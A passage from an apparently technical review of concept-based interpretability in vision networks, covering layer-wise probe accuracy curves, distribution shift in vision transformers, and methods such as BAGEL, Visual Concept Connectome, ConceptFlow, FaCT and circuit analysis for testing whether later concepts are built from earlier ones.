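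Correlations between concepts need separate treatment because some concepts, such as "has wings" and "has feathers", legitimately predict each other. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) models these correlations explicitly instead of treating every concept as independent.

A shortcut around the bottleneck, like the one in the post-hoc hybrid, can undo all these measures. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) whitens the concept units and the shortcut together, which removes any linear correlation between them. The shortcut could still encode the concepts nonlinearly, as the whitened axes did.

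## At what depth concepts become readable

TCAV gets its concept vectors by training a linear probe at each layer, so probe accuracy can also be plotted by layer for every concept. Kim and colleagues did this for GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Colour probes were accurate at every depth. Probes for objects and people were less accurate than colour probes in the early layers and improved towards the output.

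Neither network has residual connections, so the colours didn't reach the late layers through a shortcut that copied them forward. In AlexNet, the share of colour channels fell from 38% to 5%, but this is compatible with colour staying readable in late layers, because a probe can read a colour from a handful of channels.

Kim and colleagues describe the curves as "lower-bound approximations" of where the network learns each concept. The term "lower bound" makes most sense for accuracy. If a probe reaches 80% at some layer, the best possible linear probe for that layer would do at least as well, apart from luck in the test set. For depth, the curves give an upper bound. If a probe succeeds at layer 5, the concept becomes readable at layer 5 or earlier, since a better probe might have succeeded at layer 3.

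The concept images came from sources including Broden, ImageNet, a collection of faces and a search engine. Part of the gap between colours and objects could therefore come from differences between these sources. A fairer comparison would use the same photographs, labelled for both kinds of concept, and the same number of examples for each.

### Which training images matter at each depth

A layer curve doesn't show what the probe responds to. To investigate this for their "snake" and "high-low frequency" probes, Konz and colleagues estimated which of the network's training photographs had most influenced each probe's predictions. They trained their ResNet-18s on a random tenth of ImageNet, which gave an accuracy of about 45%. They estimated influence using an ensemble of 20 networks and TRAK, which scores every training image by its effect on a prediction. They then averaged each image's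 score over the test photographs.

For "snake", the most influential images in the first group of layers had textures common in snakes. In deeper groups, they were photographs of whole snakes. The snake concept didn't seem to be present at the network's third convolution. For "high-low frequency", the top images at every depth showed a busy pattern next to a smooth area. Examples include pomegranate seeds on a plain background in layers near the input, and fur on a smooth background in the third group.

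The "snake" probes at different depths may be detecting different things, even though they share a name and training photographs. This fits the usual view that early layers detect textures and late layers detect objects. However, the evidence consists of the four highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring images at each layer, which readers have to interpret by eye.

The researchers also trained sparse probes, which can use only a few activations. Halfway through training, they kept the *k* largest weights and fixed the rest at zero. These probes were much less accurate, but ranking the layers by their accuracy gave a similar order. In the third group, nearly all the most and least influential images for the sparse "snake" probes had a honeycomb pattern resembling scales. A probe limited to a few activations may therefore detect little more than snake texture, even in a fairly late layer.

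The shape of the "high-low frequency" curve may partly come from how Konz and colleagues chose the images. They took the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated certain channels in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet. That choice defines the concept by what a middle layer of another classifier detects, so it isn't surprising that accuracy peaked in the middle of ResNet-18.

### Retraining without the most influential images

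Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images for a concept, retrained the networks and trained new probes. Even removing 10,000 images, about 8% of the training set, didn't change the probes' accuracy. The researchers conclude that networks learn these concepts from many images rather than a few special ones.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the concept's location in the network didn't change. But the researchers probed the retrained networks only in the third group of layers, where average accuracy for the two concepts had been highest. If the peak for "high-low frequency" had moved to the second group while accuracy in the third stayed the same, they would not have detected the change. Measuring accuracy at every layer of each retrained network would show whether the peak moved.

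The test for "high-low frequency" used 20 images, so it was also too coarse to detect small changes. The larger test for "snake" is more informative, but its result has several possible explanations. TRAK gave most images similar scores, so removing the top-scoring ones may have differed little from removing images at random. TRAK may also have ranked the images badly.

The probes were still trained on the original snake photographs, so the removal could have harmed only the network's filters. Filters learned from lizards or ropes might separate snakes from other things quite well. The probes' training set contained about 2,200 snake photographs, so the 10,000 removed images could have included nearly all of them. That would make the result remarkable evidence of how few examples of a concept a network needs in training, but the result would be much less surprising if only a few hundred were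 removed.

### Comparing concept frequencies

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, use layer-by-layer probes to compare how often a concept occurs in a class with how often the probes detect it there. Their tool, BAGEL, averages each channel over its positions and trains one logistic regression per concept and layer. For a class *y* and a concept *c*, it calculates

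*p*(data) = share of the images in class *y* that show *c*

*p*(layer) = mean of the probe's probability for *c* over the images in class *y*

Suppose 70% of husky photographs contain snow. If a layer's probes give an average probability of snow near 0.7 for huskies, BAGEL counts the layer as matching the data. It measures agreement with either an F1 score, after rounding both numbers to "present" or "absent" at 0.5, or Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions. A graph then links classes to concepts, with different colours for links found in the data, in the layer or in both.

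The researchers applied BAGEL to eight convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, after fine-tuning them on small datasets, such as one of huskies and wolves. For datasets without concept labels, they used CLIP to decide which concepts each photograph showed. Colours and textures had higher probabilities in the early layers, and object parts in the deeper layers.

Chorna and colleagues also followed individual concepts through a VGG network trained on cats and dogs. For the class "cat", the early layers gave a mixture of relevant and irrelevant concepts. The middle layers began to separate them, and the last layer generally had high probabilities for relevant concepts and low ones for the rest. They interpret this as the network filtering and emphasising concepts.

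The same pattern could arise just because the probes became more accurate. BAGEL weights the training examples so that images with and without the concept count equally overall. If a layer contains no usable information about a concept, the best-fitting probe gives every image a probability of 0.5. With perfect information, the average probability equals the concept's true frequency. As the probes improved, the average for a concept present in 90% of cat photographs would therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the average for one present in 10% would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. This would look as if the network were strengthening one concept and suppressing the other.

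This also complicates BAGEL's search for biases. In the last block of a DenseNet-121, its graph marked "forest", "mountain" and "wood" as concepts that the network associated with a class, an association absent from the data. Such a link appears when the concept's frequency is below the threshold but the probe's average is above it. An uninformative probe, with an average close to 0.5, could easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

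Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose snow appears in 70% of husky photographs and 10% of wolf photographs, with equal numbers of each animal. A probe that recognised only the animal would give probabilities of about 0.78 for huskies and 0.14 for wolves. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, so the F1 score would be perfect even if the probe couldn't detect snow. Late layers separate the classes well, so agreement could improve with depth for this reason alone. Testing the snow probe on huskies only, with and without snow, would show whether it detects anything beyond the class.

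### Choosing a layer automatically

Researchers who need a probe for one concept often want to know which layer to use. The direct approach is to train a probe at every layer and choose the best. Doing this for 100 concepts in a network with 16 layers, with five repetitions each, requires training 8,000 probes.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method that chooses the layer automatically, based on how informative and how regular its activations are with respect to the concept. Roughly, activations are informative if knowing them reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and regular if they relate to the concept in a simple way.

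Neither informativeness nor regularity would be enough by itself. A perfect measure of informativeness would never score a later layer above the input, because layers can't add information about the photograph. A measure of regularity alone could give a high score to a layer that follows a simple pattern but has lost much of the information. We would expect a curve that rises and then falls if information becomes easier to read over the first layers and the network discards it later.

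Searching every layer for the highest accuracy also tends to overstate that accuracy. Suppose 16 layers are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard error of four points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would be about seven points too high on average. In practice, the layers share the same test images, so the bias would be smaller. The bias disappears if researchers choose the layer on one set of images and report its accuracy on another.

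### Why curves can fall near the output

Probes for the labels a network was trained to predict should do well at the last layer, but probes for other labels often do best at earlier layers. Researchers disagree about how common this is in vision transformers and what causes it.

A 2025 study by Skean and colleagues found that probes on most vision transformers improved towards the final layer. The exception was a model trained to predict an image piece by piece, which suggested that this kind of training explained the difference. Odonnat and colleagues pointed out that these experiments used only ImageNet, which had been part of the models' training data. They suspected that the final layers would do worse on images unlike those in training (distribution shift).

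Researchers took a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on a large version of ImageNet, and trained a logistic regression on the output of each block to predict the class labels of other datasets. They then fine-tuned the network on each dataset and repeated the measurements.

The frozen network's late layers did well on photographs of flowers. Relative to the intermediate layers, they did worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and worse still on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast or added speckle noise. After fine-tuning, the last layer was the best on every dataset. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the main cause of the late layers' decline, probably because layers near the output specialise in the original task.

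However, fine-tuning both makes the network familiar with the images and trains it on the labels that the probe will predict, so either could explain a rising curve afterward. The ordering of the datasets has a similar problem. Odonnat and colleagues ranked the shift by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, but noisy images are harder to classify as well as less familiar. Continuing to train the network on the new images without their class labels, then redrawing the curve, would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of training on the labels.

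### The best layer and the best place within it

The curve also depends on where in each block the probe reads its input. A transformer block contains a feedforward network that expands each token to four times its usual length, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the usual length. Odonnat and colleagues compared probes on these expanded tokens with probes on the block's output, the standard choice. The table shows the highest accuracy across all layers.

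| Images | Block output | Expanded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, changed contrast | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 34.9% |

The expanded tokens did better on the less familiar images and worse on the familiar ones. When the shift was large, their accuracy was highest in the intermediate layers and dropped sharply near the output. The accuracy curve for the block output was flatter. Odonnat and colleagues suggest this is because the residual stream still carries information from earlier layers. So a flat curve doesn't show that the late layers keep processing the concept.

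A larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters on 18 datasets. The models included ViTs trained on labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 models trained without labels, and AIMv2 models trained to predict images piece by piece. The study compared the usual probe, on the final block's output, with the best probe anywhere in the network.

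The table gives the usual probe's accuracy for the models with 307 million parameters. The number in brackets is how many percentage points higher the accuracy was at the best location.

| Model | Flowers102 | CIFAR-10 | Sketches | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 89.9% (+5.4) | 94.9% (+1.2) | 45.1% (+7.3) | 43.5% (+4.1) |
| DINOv2 | 99.6% (+0.1) | 99.0% (+0.1) | 73.9% (+2.8) | 59.6% (+8.4) |
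| DINOv3 | 99.7% (0.0) | 98.8% (+0.1) | 77.4% (+1.4) | 61.0% (+7.0) |
| AIMv2 | 99.6% (0.0) | 98.1% (+0.3) | 79.4% (+1.0) | 60.7% (+6.9) |

The expanded tokens were the best place to probe in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The final layer was the most common best depth, but intermediate layers did better on Quickdraw, a collection of quick line drawings. Probing the block output at its best layer recovered 32% of the possible gain on average, compared with 78% for the expanded tokens at their best layer. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used test accuracy to pick the best locations, and the researchers describe the gains as upper bounds.

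The gain was larger on datasets where the usual probe made more errors (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when the usual probe is 99.7% accurate, probing another location can add at most 0.3 points.

A more controlled experiment trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions, keeping the classes the same. As the corruption grew, the best depth moved towards the input and the advantage of the best location increased. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, and fine-tuning can't confound it because there was none. But the experiment only measures whether a probe fitted to clean images still works on corrupted ones. A late layer might still separate the corrupted classes along a different direction, and finding it would require a probe trained on corrupted images.

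These experiments matter for concept probing because concept images often come from a different collection than the classifier's training images. If the curve for "striped" falls near the output, the unfamiliar images might be as much the cause as the concept. Konz and colleagues took their "high-low frequency" images from ImageNet, which avoids this problem, so the fall in that curve needs another explanation, such as the late layers making little use of the pattern.

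### Separate concepts instead of dataset classes

The transformer studies probed for whole sets of classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10, so they don't show where a single property becomes readable. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) comes closer by probing for properties such as sex and age in networks that recognise individual animals. These probes did best in the second half of the network.

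Logistic regression and a linear SVM had nearly the same AUC at every layer, but a direction computed from the difference of means did much worse, peaking at an AUC of only 0.77 for sex. Two researchers could therefore get noticeably different curves for the same concept and network if only one of them used the difference of means.

A probe for sex in such a network could recognise the animals it has seen and memorise which are male, because every photograph of an individual shows the same sex. To control for this, the researchers plotted separate curves for jaguars and polar bears, holding out one individual or one zoo. Holding out a zoo also prevents the probe from relying on enclosures or lighting, which could indicate sex if one zoo has mostly females.

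Their main analyses use layer 9 because changing activations along the concept direction there gave the best trade-off between a strong effect and little damage to the network's performance. They did not choose it for having the highest probe accuracy, and the best layer for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it.

### What distorts the comparison

Differences between layers, such as the number of activations in a convolutional network, can change a probe's curve across depth even when the concept is equally easy to read from every layer. Vision transformers avoid this size difference when researchers compare only block outputs, which have the same width at every depth. It returns when they compare block outputs with the expanded tokens, which give the probe four times as many inputs. Randomly projecting the expanded tokens down to the width of the block output would show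 how much of their advantage comes from size.

Transformers also help test the role of the receptive field, because their tokens can draw on the whole image from the first layer. If objects still become readable only in late layers, small receptive fields can't be the main reason.

However, transformers have a similar pooling problem. Odonnat and colleagues probed the extra token that the network uses to make its prediction, while the follow-up averaged the tokens for the image patches. Before the first attention step, the extra token is identical for every photograph, so a probe on it can do no better than chance. The token then gathers information from the patches, layer by layer. An early rise in its curve may show only how fast it gathers that information, since the patches may have contained the concept all along.

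*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes training a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input, one patch at a time. This method needs no concept labels and attributes any loss of information to a specific layer. It can't show whether a concept such as "striped" is readable, but it could help explain why a concept probe's accuracy falls from one layer to the next. If accuracy falls after a layer whose input is easy to reconstruct, the layer has probably rearranged the information instead of discarding it.

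Concepts also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. In work by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, baseline accuracy on raw images was 84% for traffic-sign concepts and 52% for train concepts. If a layer halved the errors in both cases, accuracy would rise by 8 points for the signs and 24 for the trains, so the train curve would look much steeper. Plotting the share of the original errors that remains would show the same improvement for both.

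The concept images affect the height and shape of the curve. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, changing the labelled dataset changed the probes' directions almost completely, so the depth at which a concept becomes readable may change too. Researchers could check this by plotting the curve for each dataset. A peak at the same depth with both ADE20k and Pascal would be more convincing than a higher peak with only one of them.

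### How far "simple early, complex late" holds

The studies used different networks and labels, but their curves can still be compared by shape.

| Study | Network | What the probes predict | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alain and Bengio | ResNet-50 | The network's own classes | Improves almost to the end |
| Kim and colleagues | GoogLeNet, Inception v3 | Colours, objects, people | Colours high throughout, objects improve |
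| Konz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Snakes | Improves with depth |
| Konz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | High-low frequency | Peaks in the middle |
| Chorna and colleagues | Eight convolutional networks | Colours, textures, parts | Parts detected later (by average probability) |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Vision transformer | Classes of other datasets | Falls near the end under strong shift |
| *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* | Animal re-identification networks | Sex, age | Best in the second half |

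The usual view is best supported for objects, which are easier to read from late layers than from early ones, at least when they are among the network's classes or closely related to them. There is also fairly good evidence that simple concepts are readable in early layers, but their readability in later layers varies. Colours stayed readable in Kim and colleagues' networks, while the border between a busy and a smooth area became harder to read in ResNet-18.

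How early a concept becomes readable depends on what a probe must do to separate images that show it from images that don't, so a concept that sounds simple may not be readable early. A photograph filled with yellow is easy to recognise from its average colour, but recognising a "yellow belly" requires finding a bird's belly and ignoring yellow leaves. Most of de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' bird concepts were colours of particular body parts, and the first three groups of layers didn't seem to capture them. Their linear model on raw ImageNet photographs was only 59% accurate on average for 11 attributes, including "red", "green" and "yellow".

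A concept's usefulness for the network's task also seems to matter. The "snake" probe kept improving with depth in a network trained on snake classes, and probes for task-relevant concepts generally did better than probes for irrelevant ones. If only complexity mattered, two equally complex concepts should have similar curves even when only one is useful for the task. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture once on animal species and once on backgrounds, then comparing the curves for "snake" and "forest" in both networks. If each concept peaks late only in the network whose task requires it, the task explains more than complexity does.

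### Whether a smooth curve can hide sudden changes

A gradual average can consist entirely of sudden changes. Suppose each of four concepts jumps from 50% to 90% accuracy at a different layer.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Striped | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wheel | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
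| Airplane | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

An average over concepts can rise steadily from layer to layer even if no single concept does. Alain and Bengio's smooth curve averages over 1,000 classes, so individual classes could still change suddenly. BAGEL's curves for colours, textures and parts also average over concepts. Konz and colleagues plot each concept separately, but they average over five networks. If "snake" became readable suddenly at a slightly different depth in each network, their average would still rise gradually.

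Even for one concept in one network, the depth at which it becomes readable is an average over photographs. Clear side views of airplanes may become recognisable several layers before views of distant airplanes. The trajectories from concept whitening followed individual photographs across layers, but each point on a trajectory came from a separately fine-tuned network.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* studies language models and finds each concept's "belief layer", where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply. This layer is more useful than the one with the highest accuracy if the residual stream carries a concept forward after it has formed. But even a curve that rises almost evenly has a steepest point, so finding a belief layer doesn't show that the change was sudden. The scores also come from a separate probe at each layer, so a rise may partly reflect larger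 weights in the later probe. Researchers need to put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

One way to measure how suddenly a concept becomes readable is to divide the largest rise in probe accuracy between neighbouring layers by the total rise. The result is 0.1 if accuracy climbs evenly from 50% to 90% over ten steps, and 1 if it rises in a single jump. Random errors inflate this ratio, because the largest of several noisy steps tends to be too large. With 100 test images, the standard error at 80% accuracy is four points, as large as each step in the even climb. With 1,600 images, it falls to one point. Researchers would also need to probe every layer, since a gradual rise over four blocks looks sudden if they probe only before the first block and after the last.

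## Whether later concepts are built from earlier ones

To show that a network builds its concept of a car from its concept of a wheel, researchers need to show at least that changing "wheel" in an earlier layer changes "car" in a later one. Layer curves in which "wheel" becomes readable before "car" are not enough, because they show only the order in which the concepts become readable.

### Wheels plus asphalt

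*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps the concepts a network uses for one class and the links between concepts in different layers. The method needs about 50 images of the class and no labelled concepts.

They start at the last layer they want to study and work backwards. At that layer they cluster the activations at different positions, which divides each photograph into regions. At each earlier layer they divide these regions into smaller ones. They then black out everything outside a region, run the resulting image through the network and average each channel over its positions. Regions with similar averages form a cluster, and every cluster with enough regions counts as a concept. People name the concepts afterwards by looking at the regions.

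To test a link, the researchers train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images, which gives a concept vector **v**. Let **q** be the average activation of the later concept's cluster and *f* the layers in between. For a region of the later concept with earlier activations **a**, the sensitivity is

*S* = −∇‖*f*(**a**) − **q**‖ · **v**

*S* is positive when a small step along **v** brings the later activations closer to **q**. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their explanation requires it.) The link's weight is the share of regions with a positive *S*, much like a TCAV score. They drop links whose weights don't differ significantly from 0.5.

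For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" in the eighth convolutional layer had links to a concept called "wheel on the road" in the ninth. Near the input, an oriented pattern and the colour brown had links to "green and brown orientation". For churches, "church roof" and "sky" had links to "church roof with sky in the background".

The method guarantees part of the appearance of composition in these examples. The eighth layer's regions are pieces of the ninth layer's regions, so a picture of a wheel on a road would probably split into a wheel and some road regardless of what the network computes. Only the weights of the links are evidence that one concept affects the other.

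### What the link weights mean

The weights are hard to interpret because **q** is the average of the same regions that the researchers use to test the link. Suppose the later activation measured only how much wheel is present. Adding wheel would move regions with less wheel than average towards **q** and regions with more than average away from it. The weight would be about 0.5, and the significance test would reject the link even though the later activation depended entirely on wheel.

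If the layers in between were linear, this cancellation would be exact, and the sum of each region's *S* times its distance from **q** would be zero for every earlier concept. A weight far from 0.5 therefore depends on nonlinear layers or lopsided clusters, as well as on how much the later concept relies on the earlier one.

Kowal and colleagues also compared the shapes of these graphs across architectures, averaging over 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows their results for four groups of layers in ResNet-50. The branching factor measures how many links a concept has.

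| Group of layers | Concepts per class | Branching factor | Average link weight | Region size, share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.4 | 5.5 | 0.41 | 4% |
| Second | 8.0 | 4.9 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Third | 5.1 | 2.8 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 48% |

The branching factor generally fell towards the output in convolutional networks, but stayed about the same in transformers until the last layer. Both kinds of network ended with about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background. The last layer's link weights varied more in transformers, which the researchers interpret as a better ability to distinguish important concepts from unimportant ones. When they analysed every layer of three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about 30–40% of the way through the network.

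The researchers describe many weak concepts early and a few strong ones late. In ResNet-50, the increase in strength comes almost entirely from the last row, where the links lead to the class score and the researchers switch to ordinary TCAV scores. The change of measure could account for the increase.

Repeatedly cutting regions into pieces also affects the graph's shape, because it produces more and smaller regions in early layers. In a vision transformer, where tokens can draw on the whole image from the start, the average region still grew from 10% to 54% of the image. Kowal and colleagues present the growth of regions with depth as a check on their method, but acknowledge that they expected it from the method's design.

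Their other two checks are more informative. In one, they picked a random concept at each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts do affect the classifier's accuracy. In the other, they averaged the link weights along every path from a concept to the class. This average correlated with the total class score the network gave the concept's regions on their own. But the total is higher for concepts with more regions, and an average over whole paths can't validate any single link.

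A small extension of the first check would test whether "wheel on the road" is built from "wheel". The researchers could subtract "wheel" at the eighth layer and measure how much "wheel on the road" weakens at the ninth, instead of measuring only the final accuracy.

### From strokes to the digit 7

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) look for links between concepts that people defined in advance. They labelled two datasets with concepts at several levels and trained a small convolutional network on each.

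| | Handwritten digits | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Even or odd | Carnivore or herbivore |
| Concepts | 21, from strokes to shapes to digits | 49, from colours to body parts to traits to species |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 5 |
| Validation accuracy | 99.6% | 83.9% |

One method finds which concepts a filter responds to by creating an image of the patterns the filter has learned and overlaying it on the original picture. The combined image is run through the network, and an attention module at the end scores every concept. Repeating this for many pictures gives a list of scores for each pair of filter and concept.

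They then compare lists from filters in neighbouring layers using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pictures and *d* is the difference between a picture's ranks in the two lists. Suppose "cornered shape" at one filter ranks five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and "digit 7" at a filter in the next layer ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Then Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. If the absolute correlations of "cornered shape" with three digits are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, dividing by their sum gives 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. Mu and colleagues call these numbers transition probabilities, and they collect them in a matrix for each pair of filters.

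There were thousands of such matrices, so the researchers grouped similar ones and looked at the typical patterns. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" led to "cornered shape", which led to "digit 7". For seals, "black" and "furry" led to "tail" and "claw", then to traits such as "muscle" and "fast", and finally to "seal".

We would expect this sequence if the network built a 7 from strokes, but it could also arise if the network didn't. All the scores come from the same attention module, applied to altered versions of the same pictures. Pictures of a 7 contain both a corner and a 7, so the two scores will tend to rise together even if the two filters are unrelated. The method uses absolute values, so a correlation of −0.9 also counts as a strong link.

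The links didn't all run from simple to complex, either. On the digits, the most common connections between filters ran in both directions, such as from stroke to digit and from digit to stroke. Mu and colleagues suggest that this exchange refines the features. A network that passes information only forwards could in principle do this over several layers, but co-occurrence would also produce two-way links.

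The researchers tested the links by setting the weights between linked filters to zero. On the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, after they removed around 30% of the weights. When they instead removed weights between filters without links, accuracy was still about 60% after they removed nearly 95%. The linked connections matter more to this network, but they may also have larger weights or join more active filters. A fairer comparison would remove other connections matched for weight size and filter activity.

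On the animals, removing linked connections did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, but accuracy eventually dropped to 40%. Mu and colleagues consider this worse than guessing and conclude that the removal disrupted essential semantic structure. But the two classes are split 6:4, so a broken network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40%.

In both datasets, the outcome was accuracy on the two-class task. A more direct test of the proposed path would be to remove the connections from "cornered shape" filters and check whether the score for "digit 7" falls more than the score for "digit 0".

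A hierarchy of concepts can run from specific to general categories as well as from parts to wholes. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) uses WordNet, a database of relations between words, in which a husky is a canine, a mammal and an animal. At each layer, it selects the positions that most affect a concept, trains a linear classifier to recognise them and uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure each channel's contribution. In VGG-19, the classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of 0.04 at an early layer and about 0.8 at a late one, although the network was trained only on labels for specific classes. One channel contributed to "animal", "mammal" and "canine". Another contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier sometimes responded to wheels. These results suggest that the network groups similar animals, but they don't show which earlier concepts it combines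 to recognise a mammal.

### Contributions that add up

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid estimating links by changing the network so that they can calculate each contribution exactly. They use B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and whose output for an input **x** is

*W̃*(**x**) **x**

The weights *W̃* depend on the input but are fixed for any one photograph. A chain of such layers is then a single weighted sum, which splits into one contribution per input.

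A sparse autoencoder inserted at chosen layers of a B-cos network approximates the activations at each position as a combination of a few directions from a learned set of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this approximation. Each direction serves as a concept shared by all classes. Every class score is the sum of its concepts' contributions, and the activation of a late concept is the sum of contributions from early ones. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points compared with the same network without the autoencoder.

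In the school bus example, the early concept "yellow" supplies 4.3% of the class score, and an early "curve" supplies 2.9% of the activation of the late concept "wheel". The second figure is direct evidence that this network computes "wheel" partly from "curve", but the share is so small that "a wheel is made of curves" would be a poor summary of the calculation.

A concept's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a simple B-cos unit multiplies **w** · **x** by the cosine of the angle between **w** and **x**. With **w** = (0.6, 0.8) and **x** = (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the first input contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. Setting the first input to zero lowers the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 2.56. The output drops by 2.44 instead of 1.8 because removing the first input also reduces the weight on the second.

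Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran deletion tests. They removed concepts in order of contribution, and the class score and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, another measure of importance. In early layers, much of the initial fall came from a handful of concepts that are active in every image, but ordering by contribution still did best when the researchers left those concepts in place. They measured only effects on the classes, so they did not test the 2.9% for "curve" by deletion.

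The concepts they found fit the usual picture only loosely. The earlier layer of a DenseNet had "red dots", "curves" and "tiles", but also "small animal legs". The last layer had "baby face" and "ping-pong ball", but also "red surface". Their "early" layer came after the second of four blocks, so the network had already done a lot of processing. More concepts were shared across many classes in the earlier layer than in the later one. Concepts of very different sizes appeared at every depth, including a small "bike helmet" late in the DenseNet and a large "wooden texture" early in a transformer. This supports the suspicion that the steady growth of regions in Kowal and colleagues' graphs comes in large part from how they cut up the images.

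### Reading the weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies the weights between channels in an ordinary network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The paper calls a group of features and the weights between them a circuit. Activity in an earlier channel raises activity in a later one if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Their most thorough example is a family of channels that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each channel responding to a different orientation. Simpler curve detectors feed into these channels through 5 × 5 grids of weights. When the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the curve, so the later channel responds most when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one.

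Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these channels detect curves. Images optimised to activate the channels show curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that activate them most. The channels also respond as expected to artificial curves, and when the researchers rotate an image, one channel's response fades as the next one's grows. The researchers inferred a method for detecting curves from the incoming weights, and later channels use the curve channels' output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand to carry out the inferred method, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

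The same essay describes a car detector that combines wheels and windows. Reading notes on it, titled *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, list the car body as a third part. Weights are especially useful here because they include positions. If the weights from "window" are positive in the upper part of the filter and those from "wheel" are positive in the lower part, the channel responds to windows above wheels. A correlation between "wheel" and "car" could not distinguish this channel from one that responds to car parts in any arrangement.

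Tracing the car further is harder because the network next spreads it over channels that also respond to other things. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the essay, mentions channels that combine cars and dogs. If a channel with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible links between concepts. Even for the curve detectors, the researchers don't understand the role of many small weights.

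Circuits may also help explain why Konz and colleagues' probing found "high-low frequency" most readable in the middle of ResNet-18. Olah and colleagues studied channels for this pattern in InceptionV1 and think the network uses them to find object boundaries, especially against blurred backgrounds. If ResNet-18 does the same, its later layers could keep the boundary and discard the pattern that revealed it.

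### Which evidence supports "built"

| Evidence | Example | Supported claim | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Strokes and the digit 7 | The two concepts' scores vary together | Both are present in the same pictures |
| Gradient | Wheel, asphalt and "wheel on the road" | Small changes along one direction affect another | The vectors or the measure may not capture the concepts |
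| Exact contribution | "Curve" and "wheel" in a B-cos network | The later value is partly a sum over the earlier concept | Removing the concept may have a different effect |
| Weights | Wheels, windows and the car | The network has a direct connection of the right kind | The channels may have other meanings, or the connection may rarely matter |
| Intervention | Hand-set curve detectors | The proposed mechanism can do the job | The original may also use other routes |

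The word "built" is best justified for the curve detectors, because the weights show a mechanism and the reimplementation with hand-set weights shows that it works. The car detector is the next best case, since its weights show what the network combines, but the reimplementation covered only curves. For "wheel" in the B-cos network, "partly computed from curves" is accurate. The links found by the other two methods are better treated as hypotheses to test.

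A test of "wheel on the road" could start by training a probe for it at the eighth layer of VGG-16, where its supposed ingredients are. If the probe succeeds there, the ninth layer may have passed the concept on rather than built it. If the probe fails, researchers could remove "wheel" from the eighth layer's activations and see whether the concept weakens at the ninth. Removing "sky" or an equally large random direction should have much less effect. Moving the wheel away from the road while keeping both in the picture would show whether the later concept depends on their arrangement or just on their presence.

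### Discovered and human-defined concepts

Discovered concepts save the work of labelling and can reveal features that nobody would have thought to test. Olah and colleagues hadn't anticipated the high-low frequency detectors. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found concepts such as "ship mast" that a large dataset of labelled object parts doesn't include. Mu and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 21 concepts for digits, so they had to describe every filter in those terms, even if it had learned something else.

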